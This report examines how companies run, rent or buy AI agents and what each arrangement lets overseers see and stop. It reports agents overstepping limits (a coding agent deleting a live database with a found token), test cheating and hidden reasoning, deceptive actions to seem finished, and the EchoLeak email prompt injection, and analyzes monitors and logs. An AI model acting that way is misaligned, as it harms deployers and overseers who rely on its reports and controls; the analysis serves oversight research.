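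BNY's digital employees are only part of the AI it runs. The bank reports in *AI In the Next Phase* that engineers and other staff build agents on its own platform, Eliza, and that it had 75 percent more AI solutions in production at the end of the third quarter of 2025 than a quarter earlier. Eliza runs models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to a summary of Forrester's post. BNY therefore directs its agents like staff but rents the models, which is the second of the five arrangements.

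Forrester concludes that the strategy is working and cites the bank's 2025 results, including 21 percent growth in pre-tax income. Those results cover the whole bank, so crediting any share of them to the agents would require a comparison with similar banks.

### Finished agents

Many companies buy agents that vendors have already built, and some vendors market these products as staff. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article published by IBM, gives the example of Junior, an agent from the startup Kuse. Customers use similar language. In a survey described in Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, 23 percent of managers said their company lists agents on its organizational or work charts. A listing there doesn't show who built the agent or what it can access.

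Access mattered most at PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched an unrelated file and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The token allowed every kind of operation, including deletion. Within nine seconds the agent had deleted the live customer database and its backup.

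Crane had written safety rules into the agent's configuration, so the agent had instructions much as an employee would, but those rules were only text for the model to read. Railway's system accepted the token without asking for confirmation, and the token was not restricted to the task or the environment. Four companies each controlled part of the arrangement, and none had set a limit that would have stopped the deletion.

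Larger organizations have to decide which department is in charge of an agent. James Cook, a consultant at IBM, described to Aquino an HR agent that explains the parental leave policy, calculates whether someone is eligible, suggests dates and files the request. If it gets the policy wrong, responsibility might fall to HR, IT, compliance or whoever owns the leave process. A human HR officer might do all four tasks too, but would report to one boss. Coase would have recognized the unclear responsibility for the agent as a cost of organizing work inside the firm.

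### Rented models as insiders

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his reasoning. Engineers could trace a fault in older software to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behavior to its training data or parameters. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella wants companies to treat models as insider risks, security departments' term for people whose legitimate access would let them do damage. Like any capable insider, a model could do damage without being malicious, by making a mistake or falling under an attacker's control.

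The central recommendation of *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company can rent the model, but it should decide what the model may access and do, and enforce those decisions with software the model can't change. The paper traces this recommendation to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions. PocketOS's written rules didn't meet that standard, but a token without permission to delete anything would have.

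Nadella's essay lists seven principles. The right-hand column applies them to the pump manufacturer's invoice agent.

| Principle | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| No model is the only one an important outcome depends on, or checks its own work | A second vendor's model reviews large payments and can take over during an outage |
| Every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read | A log that the agent can't edit shows which delivery it matched to each invoice |
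| Tests cover failures and attacks as well as successes | Staff regularly put forged invoices in the queue |
| The organization sets access and permissions independently | The payment software refuses any amount above a limit, whatever the agent requests |
| Audits don't rely on the model under review | An auditor reconstructs payments from bank and warehouse records |
| An authorized person can stop the model in the middle of a task | The finance director can halt a half-finished batch |
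| Those affected hear about failures promptly | Suppliers learn quickly if the agent has exposed their bank details |

The essay also warns against relying on models to monitor each other, since a company could end up with one opaque system inside another and a third monitoring both.

Most of these measures cost about the same for 3,000 invoices as for 30,000. If they added $1,500 a month to the manufacturer's fixed cost of $6,000, the break-even volume for running its own agent would rise from 13,333 invoices a month to 16,667. So Nadella's advice is easier for a bank to follow than for a small manufacturer, which might instead give an outside service copies of its invoices but no login.

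Microsoft has a commercial reason to make this argument, because it sells software for managing models and agents as well as access to the models. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nadella warned companies in July 2026 that they were paying for AI twice, when several executives were worried about how much access AI labs were gaining. This concern is much like the concern that a vendor will keep what its agent learns from a customer. The security argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's motives, though, and the PocketOS case supports it.

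Microsoft's tone has changed as well. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some workplace agents might turn against their users, but also predicted that successful organizations would treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". A year later, at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney, Nadella told companies that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares this to how a bank treats a brilliant analyst, who doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account just for being brilliant. Neely suggests that companies enter each agent in the register that records which employees may approve what. Giving each agent an identity lets the company grant and revoke its permissions without affecting anyone else, and lets a log show which agent acted.

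### Microsoft's rules for its own models

Nadella's principles apply to companies that deploy models. In September 2026, Microsoft also published a draft code for the models it makes, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and they must communicate in ways people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). They also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026).

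Another rule treats any violation of the code as a failure. If the invoice agent cleared its backlog by bypassing a required approval, it would have failed the task even though every invoice was paid. This rule addresses the problem of rewarding the agent based only on how many invoices are left in the queue, as long as whoever scores it in training notices the violation.

Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft's 37-page draft code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would take public comments for six weeks and then use the code in training. The code therefore can't be judged by the behavior of models that companies were already using in 2026.

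Microsoft's draft code of conduct resembles a staff handbook, except that the supplier writes it. A company that rents a Microsoft model could add its own instructions, but it couldn't rewrite the code the model was trained on. The draft also rejects legal personhood for AI, so an agent would follow a code of conduct as an employee does but would never become a party to a contract.

### Companies that use their own models

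AI developers are the most integrated users of agents, because the same company trains the model, runs it and directs its work. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes most of the code.

The share of code that agents write doesn't show how useful the code is or how carefully anyone read it. The more code agents write, the more there is to check, so probably either checking has become a larger part of engineers' jobs or software now does some of it.

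Anthropic doesn't face hold-up by a model vendor, and it can use what it learns from its own engineers' work to improve the model. Few other companies could copy this arrangement. A bank that wanted the same independence would have to run an open model or train its own, and even BNY, with all its resources, rents models from vendors.

### Building software with agents

Companies can also use agents to write software they would otherwise have bought. In the first quarter of 2026, many investors expected this to ruin software vendors, and the S&P index of software and services companies fell by about 25 percent. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that the fear was overstated for most kinds of business software.

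The paper cites a rule of thumb that running, maintaining and eventually retiring a program accounts for 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost. If a program costs $100,000 over its life and $30,000 of that is development, agents that cut the development cost by 80 percent reduce the total by only $24,000. Agents can do some of the maintenance too, but the company also has new expenses, such as model fees and checking what the agents wrote.

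The paper examines seven factors in whether a company should build software or buy it: cost, competitive advantage, how specific the software is to the company, lock-in, speed, quality and compliance, and the company's ability to manage the work. Agents strengthen the case for building on most of these factors, but vendors use agents too. A custom program may give a company a competitive advantage today, but it will stop being rare if every competitor can have one written cheaply. The paper predicts that the lasting advantage will come from directing and checking agents well.

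Compliance requirements favor buying software over building it with coding agents. An established vendor already has certificates and audit documents. Suppliers of coding agents disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful, so a company that builds its own payroll program has nobody to share the blame with if something goes wrong.

The paper sorts business software into four groups.

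| Kind of software | Examples | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Simple reports, internal tools | Build |
| Differentiating custom applications | Customer-facing features, the company's own process automation | Consider building first |
| Regulated standard applications | Financial reporting, health records | Buy from a certified vendor |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, core accounting and planning systems | Buy, and perhaps build additions |

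These recommendations apply only to companies that can supervise the agents. According to the paper, building isn't viable below some level of skill, however good the other reasons for it. The pump manufacturer might have an agent write a report on late deliveries, but it should probably keep buying its accounting system.

The framework is conceptual, and the paper says it would be premature to test it because companies don't yet have the cost data. Some of its evidence on quality is also old, such as a 2024 finding that over 62 percent of programs written by language models had exploitable weaknesses. By the paper's own figures, early coding agents solved about 14 percent of problems on a standard software repair test in 2024, and leading ones were solving about 80 percent by early 2026. The compliance argument should last longer, because a better agent still doesn't come with a certificate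 or accept liability.

### Practice and prediction

The cases fall at different points along the range from integrated to contracted.

| Case | Who supplies the model | Who directs the work | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own coding | Anthropic | Anthropic's engineers | Self-run model, though not an open one |
| BNY's digital employees | Several AI developers | BNY's managers | Rented model |
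| PocketOS's coding agent | Anthropic, through Cursor | PocketOS, within Cursor's design | Packaged agent |
| Synthpop's patient intake for hospitals | Not stated | Mainly Synthpop | Outcome service, if hospitals pay for completed intakes |

Synthpop is a startup that automates patient intake for hospitals, and Krass describes it as a company built around agents as team members. The same agent can therefore be a colleague inside the vendor and a contractor to the hospital. A hospital that counted its digital employees would record none, even if agents handled intake for every new patient. Counts like BNY's also leave out a company that hires an agent from a marketplace for an afternoon. Amazon's suggestion of charging for each candidate screened shows how a vendor could sell results, but not how many customers buy them.

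Surveys have a similar weakness. Aquino cites a 2026 report by IBM's research institute in which 55 percent of organizations were developing or deploying an "agentic AI operating model". IBM sells AI products and consulting, and the article doesn't give the sample size. The figure also combines organizations still developing such a model with those already using one, and doesn't separate building from buying. Observed behavior is a better guide where it exists. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* cites a study of more than 129,000 public GitHub projects, which found that between 16 and 23 percent had adopted coding agents within months of the agents' general release. But the study covers only programming, where agents were strongest.

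The mixed case, in which a company rents the model but directs the agent like staff, seems to be the usual form of integration outside the AI developers. BNY works this way, Nadella recommends it, and almost all the agent products Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three families of models. Nobody has measured what share of companies do the same. If most do, then most companies that have integrated their agents still depend on a vendor for the model, which is the part they understand least.

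The first tasks BNY gave to in-house agents were code repair and payment checks, as nearly every theory predicts. A bank with 48,100 employees has enough volume to cover the fixed cost. Its old code is unlike anyone else's, so an outside supplier would have to make an investment specific to BNY to learn it. The quality of a code repair is hard to measure, which favors close direction. Klein and Wieczorek expected payments to stay under one organization because the results have to agree with each other. A bank also has confidential data to protect. The buy-or-build paper recommends buying core banking systems, which seems to conflict with BNY's choice, but a tool that checks payment instructions could count as one of the additions the paper allows.

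Simon's theory, in which the employer gains from choosing the task later, fits less well because BNY gave its first digital employees narrow, fixed jobs. BNY seems to have wanted control over access more than the freedom to reassign them. This is weak evidence against the theory, because many human employees also have narrow jobs, and a manager may value being able to change an agent's duties without ever having done so.

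Telling lock-in apart from measurement would take tasks on which the two theories disagree.

| Task | If lock-in decides | If difficulty of measurement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to one manufacturer's unusual part codes (specific, easy to check) | Inside | Outside is acceptable |
| Judging whether a standard pump can handle a corrosive liquid (common, hard to check) | Outside is acceptable | Inside |

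Legal work is closest to the second row. Much of it is similar from client to client, and few clients can easily judge the advice, yet Zhang and colleagues found that companies mostly kept outsourcing it as AI improved. This is some evidence against measurement as the deciding factor. But law firms have reputations to protect and can be sued for bad advice, so a client may not need to measure quality as closely as it would with a new vendor of agents. A better test would follow many companies that use agents for the same task and record who holds the agent's memory, how the company checks the work, and whether the company brings the agent in-house or moves it outside when either changes.

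## What each arrangement lets an overseer see and stop

Whether a company runs an agent itself or buys the agent's work determines who can watch the agent and who can stop it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after something goes wrong, including the instructions the agent received, the actions it took, the reasoning it wrote out, and recent changes to the model or the software around it. Several companies may each hold part of this information.

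According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the company that runs an agent can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a company whose service the agent uses, such as a bank or a booking site, sees only the requests sent to that service. The power to intervene is also divided, because limiting an agent's access, halting it and retraining its model are separate abilities.

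### From the company's own computers to a marketplace

If the pump manufacturer runs an open model itself, it has the full record of its invoice agent, including all its written reasoning. It can cut the agent's access, shut down the computer or retrain the model without asking anyone. But it may know little about how the developer trained the model, and nobody outside is watching. Chan and colleagues note that agents run this way bypass the companies that could otherwise monitor them. A cloud provider might notice a very large deployment from the computing it uses, but probably not one that handles 3,000 invoices a month.

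A manufacturer that rents the model can still see most of this, because its own software writes each request and carries out each action. But it sees only the reasoning the vendor returns, and it can retrain the model only through whatever fine-tuning the vendor offers.

The vendor of a rented model sees only part of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 actions that customers' agents had requested through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one agent's session, so it had to judge each action alone. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a person reviewed the agent's work afterwards.

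With a packaged agent, the vendor's software keeps the log and the customer sees what the product displays. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, ten displayed detailed actions along with the model's reasoning, and six displayed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four autonomous ones, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, had no documented way to do so. On some business platforms the customer could only stop every agent at once, so the manufacturer might have to shut down its support agent to stop its invoice agent.

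A packaged agent can also change in two places, the model and the vendor's software. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes that affected the company's coding agent, its kit for building agents and its Cowork product. The changes did not affect the API, so customers who had written all their own software around the rented model avoided these problems.

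If the manufacturer buys an outcome service, it sees only the invoices it sends and the results it gets back. The service company can change the model without telling anyone. The manufacturer can stop sending invoices, but it can't halt a batch already in progress or take back copies of invoices it has already sent. It could ask for a contract that lets it inspect the logs, though a service company that competes on its methods has a reason to refuse.

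A marketplace agent's methods are hidden in the same way, and the agent may also pass the work on to other agents. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents can create sub-agents and that no method existed for detecting when they had. The files on the manufacturer's 900 disputed invoices might therefore reach an operator that neither the manufacturer nor the marketplace knows about. Because the relationship ends with the task, the seller has little reason to keep records in case someone finds a mistake months later.

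| Arrangement | Who sees instructions and actions | Who sees the written reasoning | Who knows of changes to the model | Who can limit access | Who can halt the agent | Who can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run open model | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, apart from the original training | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Rented model | Deployer in full; vendor request by request | Vendor; deployer as far as the vendor returns it | Vendor; deployer if told | Deployer | Deployer; vendor by refusing service | Vendor |
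| Packaged agent | Vendor; deployer as far as the product displays them | Model developer; others as far as it returns it | Model developer; others if told | Deployer, within the product's settings | Vendor; deployer if the product has a stop control | Model developer |
| Outcome service | Vendor | Vendor or its model supplier | Vendor or its model supplier | Deployer for its own documents; vendor for the rest | Vendor | Vendor or its model supplier |
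| Marketplace agent | Seller, unless it passes the work on | Seller or its supplier | Seller or its supplier | Deployer for its own files; seller for the rest | Seller, perhaps the marketplace | Seller or its supplier |

### How long the records last

An overseer can inspect a record only while somebody keeps it. According to Ezell and colleagues, under its 2025 terms Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it. Vendors revise these terms, and individual contracts can differ, so a deployer needs to check its own terms.

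Suppose the invoice agent starts paying a fraudulent supplier in November and an auditor notices in March. Under a 30-day rule, the vendor deleted its copy of the November record before the new year. A manufacturer that rents the model can check its own log if it kept one, but a manufacturer with a packaged agent may never have had its own log.

A vendor with a zero-retention policy can still intervene while the agent works. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that blocks a harmful message without storing the conversation. The vendor can check requests against a clear rule, such as a ban on certain tools, and refuse any that break it. But it needs stored records to detect a problem that appears only across hundreds of requests.

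An overseer needs to treat an agent's written reasoning with more caution than the rest of the log. Ezell and colleagues cite research on an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a coding test. The same research found that penalizing such reasoning in training can lead a model to hide the behavior. Other work they cite found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. So a customer who sees no bad plan in the reasoning can't tell whether the agent had none or learned in training to leave it out, and only the company that trained the model knows what the training penalized.

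### Context and control of the model

The party best able to judge an action often can't change the model. Suppose the invoice agent replaces a steel supplier's bank account number. An accounts clerk can phone the supplier and ask whether it has changed banks. The change looks to the vendor like a permitted edit to a database field.

But the vendor can compare customers. If agents at 40 companies began changing bank details after the same update, each company might see a single odd entry, while the vendor could find the pattern and withdraw the update for all 40. The vendor can also fix flaws that customers can't. One such flaw, EchoLeak, allowed an email containing hidden instructions to make the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent reveal a customer's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the product for its customers after researchers reported the flaw. However, Ezell and colleagues point out that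 the public notices left out the details that would explain why the agent complied, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the fix was.

To use this advantage, a vendor has to look at what customers' agents do, and privacy rules often prevent that. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. The company's tests missed the decline, and its privacy controls then limited how engineers could examine users' conversations, especially ones that users had not reported as feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal tests and its employees' own use of the product also missed all three of the Claude Code faults of 2026.

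In both cases, customers' complaints exposed a problem that the vendor's own checks had missed. A deployer can make its complaint more useful by attaching the record of the bad run, which gives the vendor context and permission to look. OpenAI, for example, lets users include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem, so staff can find the logs. A customer with zero retention would have to send its own copy.

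Monitoring the agent conflicts with protecting what it learns. If the manufacturer bars its vendor from reading supplier records, so that rivals can't benefit from them, the vendor is also less likely to notice that the agent is misbehaving. Chan and colleagues suggest matching access to need, for example by giving investigators summary statistics first and identifiable records only if they show a compelling reason. For the invoice agent, the vendor might routinely receive counts of payments, refusals and changed bank details, and ask for the documents only if a count jumped.

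### Standing access and the deletion at PocketOS

An integrated agent is easier to watch than a contracted one, and in some ways easier than a person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design an agent, unlike a human employee, to record its activities automatically and in detail. But an integrated agent also has standing access, so it can do more damage before anyone reads the record.

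As users of Claude Code gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving each action and more on stepping in. Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without action-by-action approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Relying on interruption can be reasonable when a mistake in a draft unfolds slowly. It couldn't have helped PocketOS, a car rental software company whose coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds.

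The table lists the controls that each of the four companies held.

| Company | Role | Controls it held | What happened in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | Files and tokens within the agent's reach, written rules, separate backups | A powerful token was in a file the agent could read, and the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old |
| Cursor | Coding tool | Software that carries out the model's commands, including approval steps | Its advertised guardrails against destructive commands didn't stop the deletion |
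| Anthropic | Model developer | Training of the model and access to it | The model chose a destructive command without asking |
| Railway | Hosting company | Token permissions, confirmation steps, delays and recovery copies | It carried out the deletion at once, but later recovered the data |

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that nothing warned the company that the token could also delete data, and that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, largely supports Crane on this point. Even Railway's narrowest token allowed every action within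 one environment, so a token for changing domains on the live service could also delete the live data.

Requiring human approval might not have helped either, because a hurried reviewer could easily have approved the command. It identified the storage volume only by a long code, and according to Aquino, the volume had the same name in the test and live environments.

A delay would have worked whatever the agent's reason for acting. Railway already held deletions that customers made on its website for 48 hours, but the agent used an older API route that had no delay. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since applied the delay to both. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data within about three days, apparently in full. By then, rental businesses had spent a Saturday meeting customers whose bookings they couldn't find, and Crane had been helping them reconstruct reservations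 from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane also published the agent's explanation for deleting the data. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but it wrote this afterwards, in answer to an accusing question from Crane. Any reasoning it wrote before running the command would be better evidence, though the same doubts about whether such reasoning is faithful would apply.

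The make-or-buy choice affected the outcome mainly through access. A self-run open model with the same token could have deleted the same database. An outside company given a copy of the code, without the token or access to PocketOS's computers, could have written bad software but couldn't have deleted the database. PocketOS could have had the same protection with an integrated agent by running it on a machine with no live credentials.

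Delaying payments would also make the pump manufacturer's log more useful. The company processes about 150 invoices each working day. If the agent pays them immediately and a clerk checks the log every morning, a fault could affect 150 payments before anyone sees it. If the payment software holds payments until the following afternoon, the clerk can cancel all 150. Suppliers are paid a day later, which hardly matters on 30-day terms.

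### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from an ordinary script because the token identified only the customer's account. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, labels on an agent's messages or actions that show an AI agent is involved and, if necessary, which one. An identifier could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the agent's permissions and who is responsible for it. If the invoice agent flooded a steel supplier's portal with requests, the supplier could see whom to call, or refuse agents that lacked a particular certificate.

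Some companies, such as BNY, already give agents their own logins for internal use. Outside the company, agents are identified much less consistently. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products published stable identifying details that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed each web request, which lets a website confirm where the request came from. This signature identifies the product, but not necessarily the customer or the particular run.

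*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each instance of an agent its own identifier, since two copies of the same agent may do different things. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, but also that someone could steal an identifier or use it to pick targets. The PocketOS case suggests another weakness, because the agent wrote its own request using a token it had found, and the request would have carried an identifier only if software outside the model had added one.

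When Hugging Face was broken into in 2026, it detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic or ask it to intervene. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim submit evidence of an interaction and let the vendor quickly find the run behind it, without requiring operators to disclose their identity all the time. The protocol would help most with agents that rely on a vendor, since an attacker running an open model would have no vendor to answer the request.

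Activity logs are further along, and many agent products already keep some. The AIUC-1 certification standard for AI agents requires a record of the full chain of actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Reconstructing the PocketOS deletion would still require combining Cursor's record of commands, Anthropic's record of the model's output and Railway's record of requests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that clocks may disagree across such systems. It also calls for logs to cover what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant false information there long before it causes harm. However, logs this detailed would give attackers a reason to steal them.

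The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for systems it classifies as high-risk, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation to other agents, and that six months may be too short to uncover a slow attack. Amendments have postponed the main high-risk requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An agent that only matches invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

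Public incident reporting relies mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database documents the PocketOS deletion with news articles. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated April 27, lists "significant data loss", although Railway told Crane that day that it had recovered the data. These sources normally lack the logs, reasoning and change records that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary to find a cause. They propose that reports include redacted logs and the exact model version, and that companies keep the full records for investigators to request.

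Some reporting is becoming compulsory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers of the models that pose the greatest systemic risk to reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents. A small deployer like PocketOS can publish its own account, as Crane did, but it has no standard way to obtain the records the other three companies hold.

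## Detecting rare misaligned behavior

Suppose the pump manufacturer's invoice agent pays $9,400 for steel castings although the warehouse has no record of their arrival. The log shows the invoice, the missing delivery record and the payment, but not why the agent paid. The agent may have made an honest error, for example by misreading a blurred order number and matching the invoice to another delivery. Someone may have compromised the agent by hiding an instruction in the invoice file. Or the agent may have noticed the missing record and paid anyway because its training rewarded it for clearing the queue, which is the only one of the three cases where its behavior is misaligned.

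An investigator can seldom tell from one bad payment what caused it, but can learn more by repeating the task and changing one thing at a time. If the agent stops making the payment when given a clean scan, the cause was probably an honest error. If it stops when the hidden text is removed, someone probably compromised the agent. If it still pays when the record is plainly missing, and does so more often when the queue is long, misalignment is the most likely explanation. Models don't respond the same way every time, so the investigator needs to run each variation many times on the version of the model that made the payment.

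More than one explanation of an incident can be true. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, so they had it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

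Companies have a stake in which explanation people accept. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents came from the misconfiguration and were not "evidence of misaligned goals", but it later backed away from this claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

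### Once in 10,000 tasks

Since repetition is the best evidence, a company that sees more tasks can learn more. Suppose the manufacturer's support agent misbehaves in one task in 10,000, by telling a pump owner that it has checked the manual when it hasn't. With 2,000 tickets a month, the chance that this happens even once in a month is

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 tickets, or 15 months, to have a 95 percent chance of a single case. A month without one proves little. Even if the agent misbehaved in one task in 670, there would be a 5 percent chance of a clean month.

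A vendor that watches 10 million tasks a month, the work of 5,000 customers this size, has about 1,000 cases to find. Suppose its automatic monitor catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good tasks. Of about 10,500 alarms, only 500, or one in 21, are real. Reducing false alarms would increase that share more than catching more cases would. If the monitor caught all 1,000 cases, one alarm in 11 would be real. If it still caught only half but wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of good tasks, one alarm in three would be real.

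If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the vendor needs about 16 full-time people, none of whom knows which pump a deployer's customer owns. Divided among the deployers, the same alarms come to about two each per month. That is half an hour's work for a deployer's support clerk, who can look up the pump and phone its owner.

To combine them, the vendor would have to send each customer its alarms with the record of the task, and the customer would have to return a verdict before the vendor deletes its copy of the record. The vendor would also need permission to compare verdicts across customers. It would need only the verdict and the model version for that, so the manufacturer could keep its customers' details to itself.

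Finding the cause takes much more. According to the news site The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. No vendor would offer this access to 5,000 customers, so an outside body would probably have to investigate on their behalf. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in this pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

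The 18 percent figure assumes that misbehavior is equally likely in every task, which is probably untrue. According to its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish or to seem to finish. A deployer can therefore concentrate review on the hardest tasks. If all the misbehavior falls in the hardest 1 percent of tickets, the rate there is one in 100, and a clerk who reviews the 20 hardest tickets each month will cover as many cases as one who reviews all 2,000. But the clerk has to be able to tell which tickets were hard for the agent, and these may not be the ones people find hard.

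Even a developer that holds all the records can miss a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered them in August, about seven months after the incident, and only because it was assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

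### Monitors with the same blind spots

In that search, Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, and models that share their training may also share their faults. Imas and colleagues point out that people have different strengths and gaps, while copies of one model have the same ones. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Each has a competence of 1.8 alone, because the formula gives more weight to the weaker skill. Together they average 5 at both skills, which gives them a competence of 5. Two copies of the coder would still have a competence of 1.8.

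Their model is about output, but checking should work similarly. If training has taught the support agent that skipping the manual is acceptable, a monitor built on the same AI model may not flag it. The table shows what a second monitor would add for the vendor with 1,000 cases, if each monitor catches half of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good tasks.

| Monitors | When the vendor investigates | Cases caught | False alarms |
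|---|---|---|---|
| One | It raises an alarm | 500 | About 10,000 |
| Two that make identical errors | Either raises an alarm | 500 | About 10,000 |
| Two with unrelated errors | Either raises an alarm | 750 | About 20,000 |
| Two with unrelated errors | Both raise an alarm | 250 | About 10 |

A second monitor helps only if its errors differ from the first's. If their errors are unrelated, the vendor can use the second monitor either to catch more cases or to nearly eliminate false alarms. In practice, the errors will partly overlap, even when the monitors come from different developers, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A vendor could measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both monitors miss.

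Using several suppliers should help if their products run on different models. Two brands may well run on the same model, since almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined used one of three model families. The manufacturer could have a second developer's model also answer 200 of the 2,000 tickets each month and ask a clerk to review the disagreements. It would pay for those tickets twice and let another company see its customers' data. Splitting the tickets evenly between two vendors would be cheaper and would limit the damage from one vendor's bad update to half the tickets, but the manufacturer would not have two answers to the same ticket to compare.

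Shared faults can also affect whole markets. Hadfield and Koh explain that when AI agents buy on people's behalf, their mistakes distort market prices unless each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents of 5,000 manufacturers all underrate the same foundry, the errors add up, even if each manufacturer is small.

### Reasons to look and reasons to report

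A vendor that finds a fault early can fix it before it drives customers away, but it may lose sales at once if it reports the fault. Customers can make this worse by comparing vendors on the number of faults they report. Suppose two vendors' agents have the same fault, which occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and each vendor handles 10 million tasks. The first vendor's monitor catches half the cases, so it reports 500, while the second's catches a tenth, so it reports 100. The second vendor appears five times safer only because its monitor misses more. A customer would do better to ask what share of deliberately planted faults each monitor finds.

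Penalties for bad work can also discourage reporting. Suppose the manufacturer checks one closed ticket in ten and deducts $50 from the support vendor's fee for each wrong answer it finds. An unreported error then costs the vendor $5 on average. If the manufacturer charges only $4 for each error the vendor reports, the vendor saves $1 on average by reporting it, and both the $4 and the $5 are still above the $3.38 at which careful work begins to pay. But $1 per error won't pay for much searching, so this contract encourages the vendor to report known errors more than to look for others.

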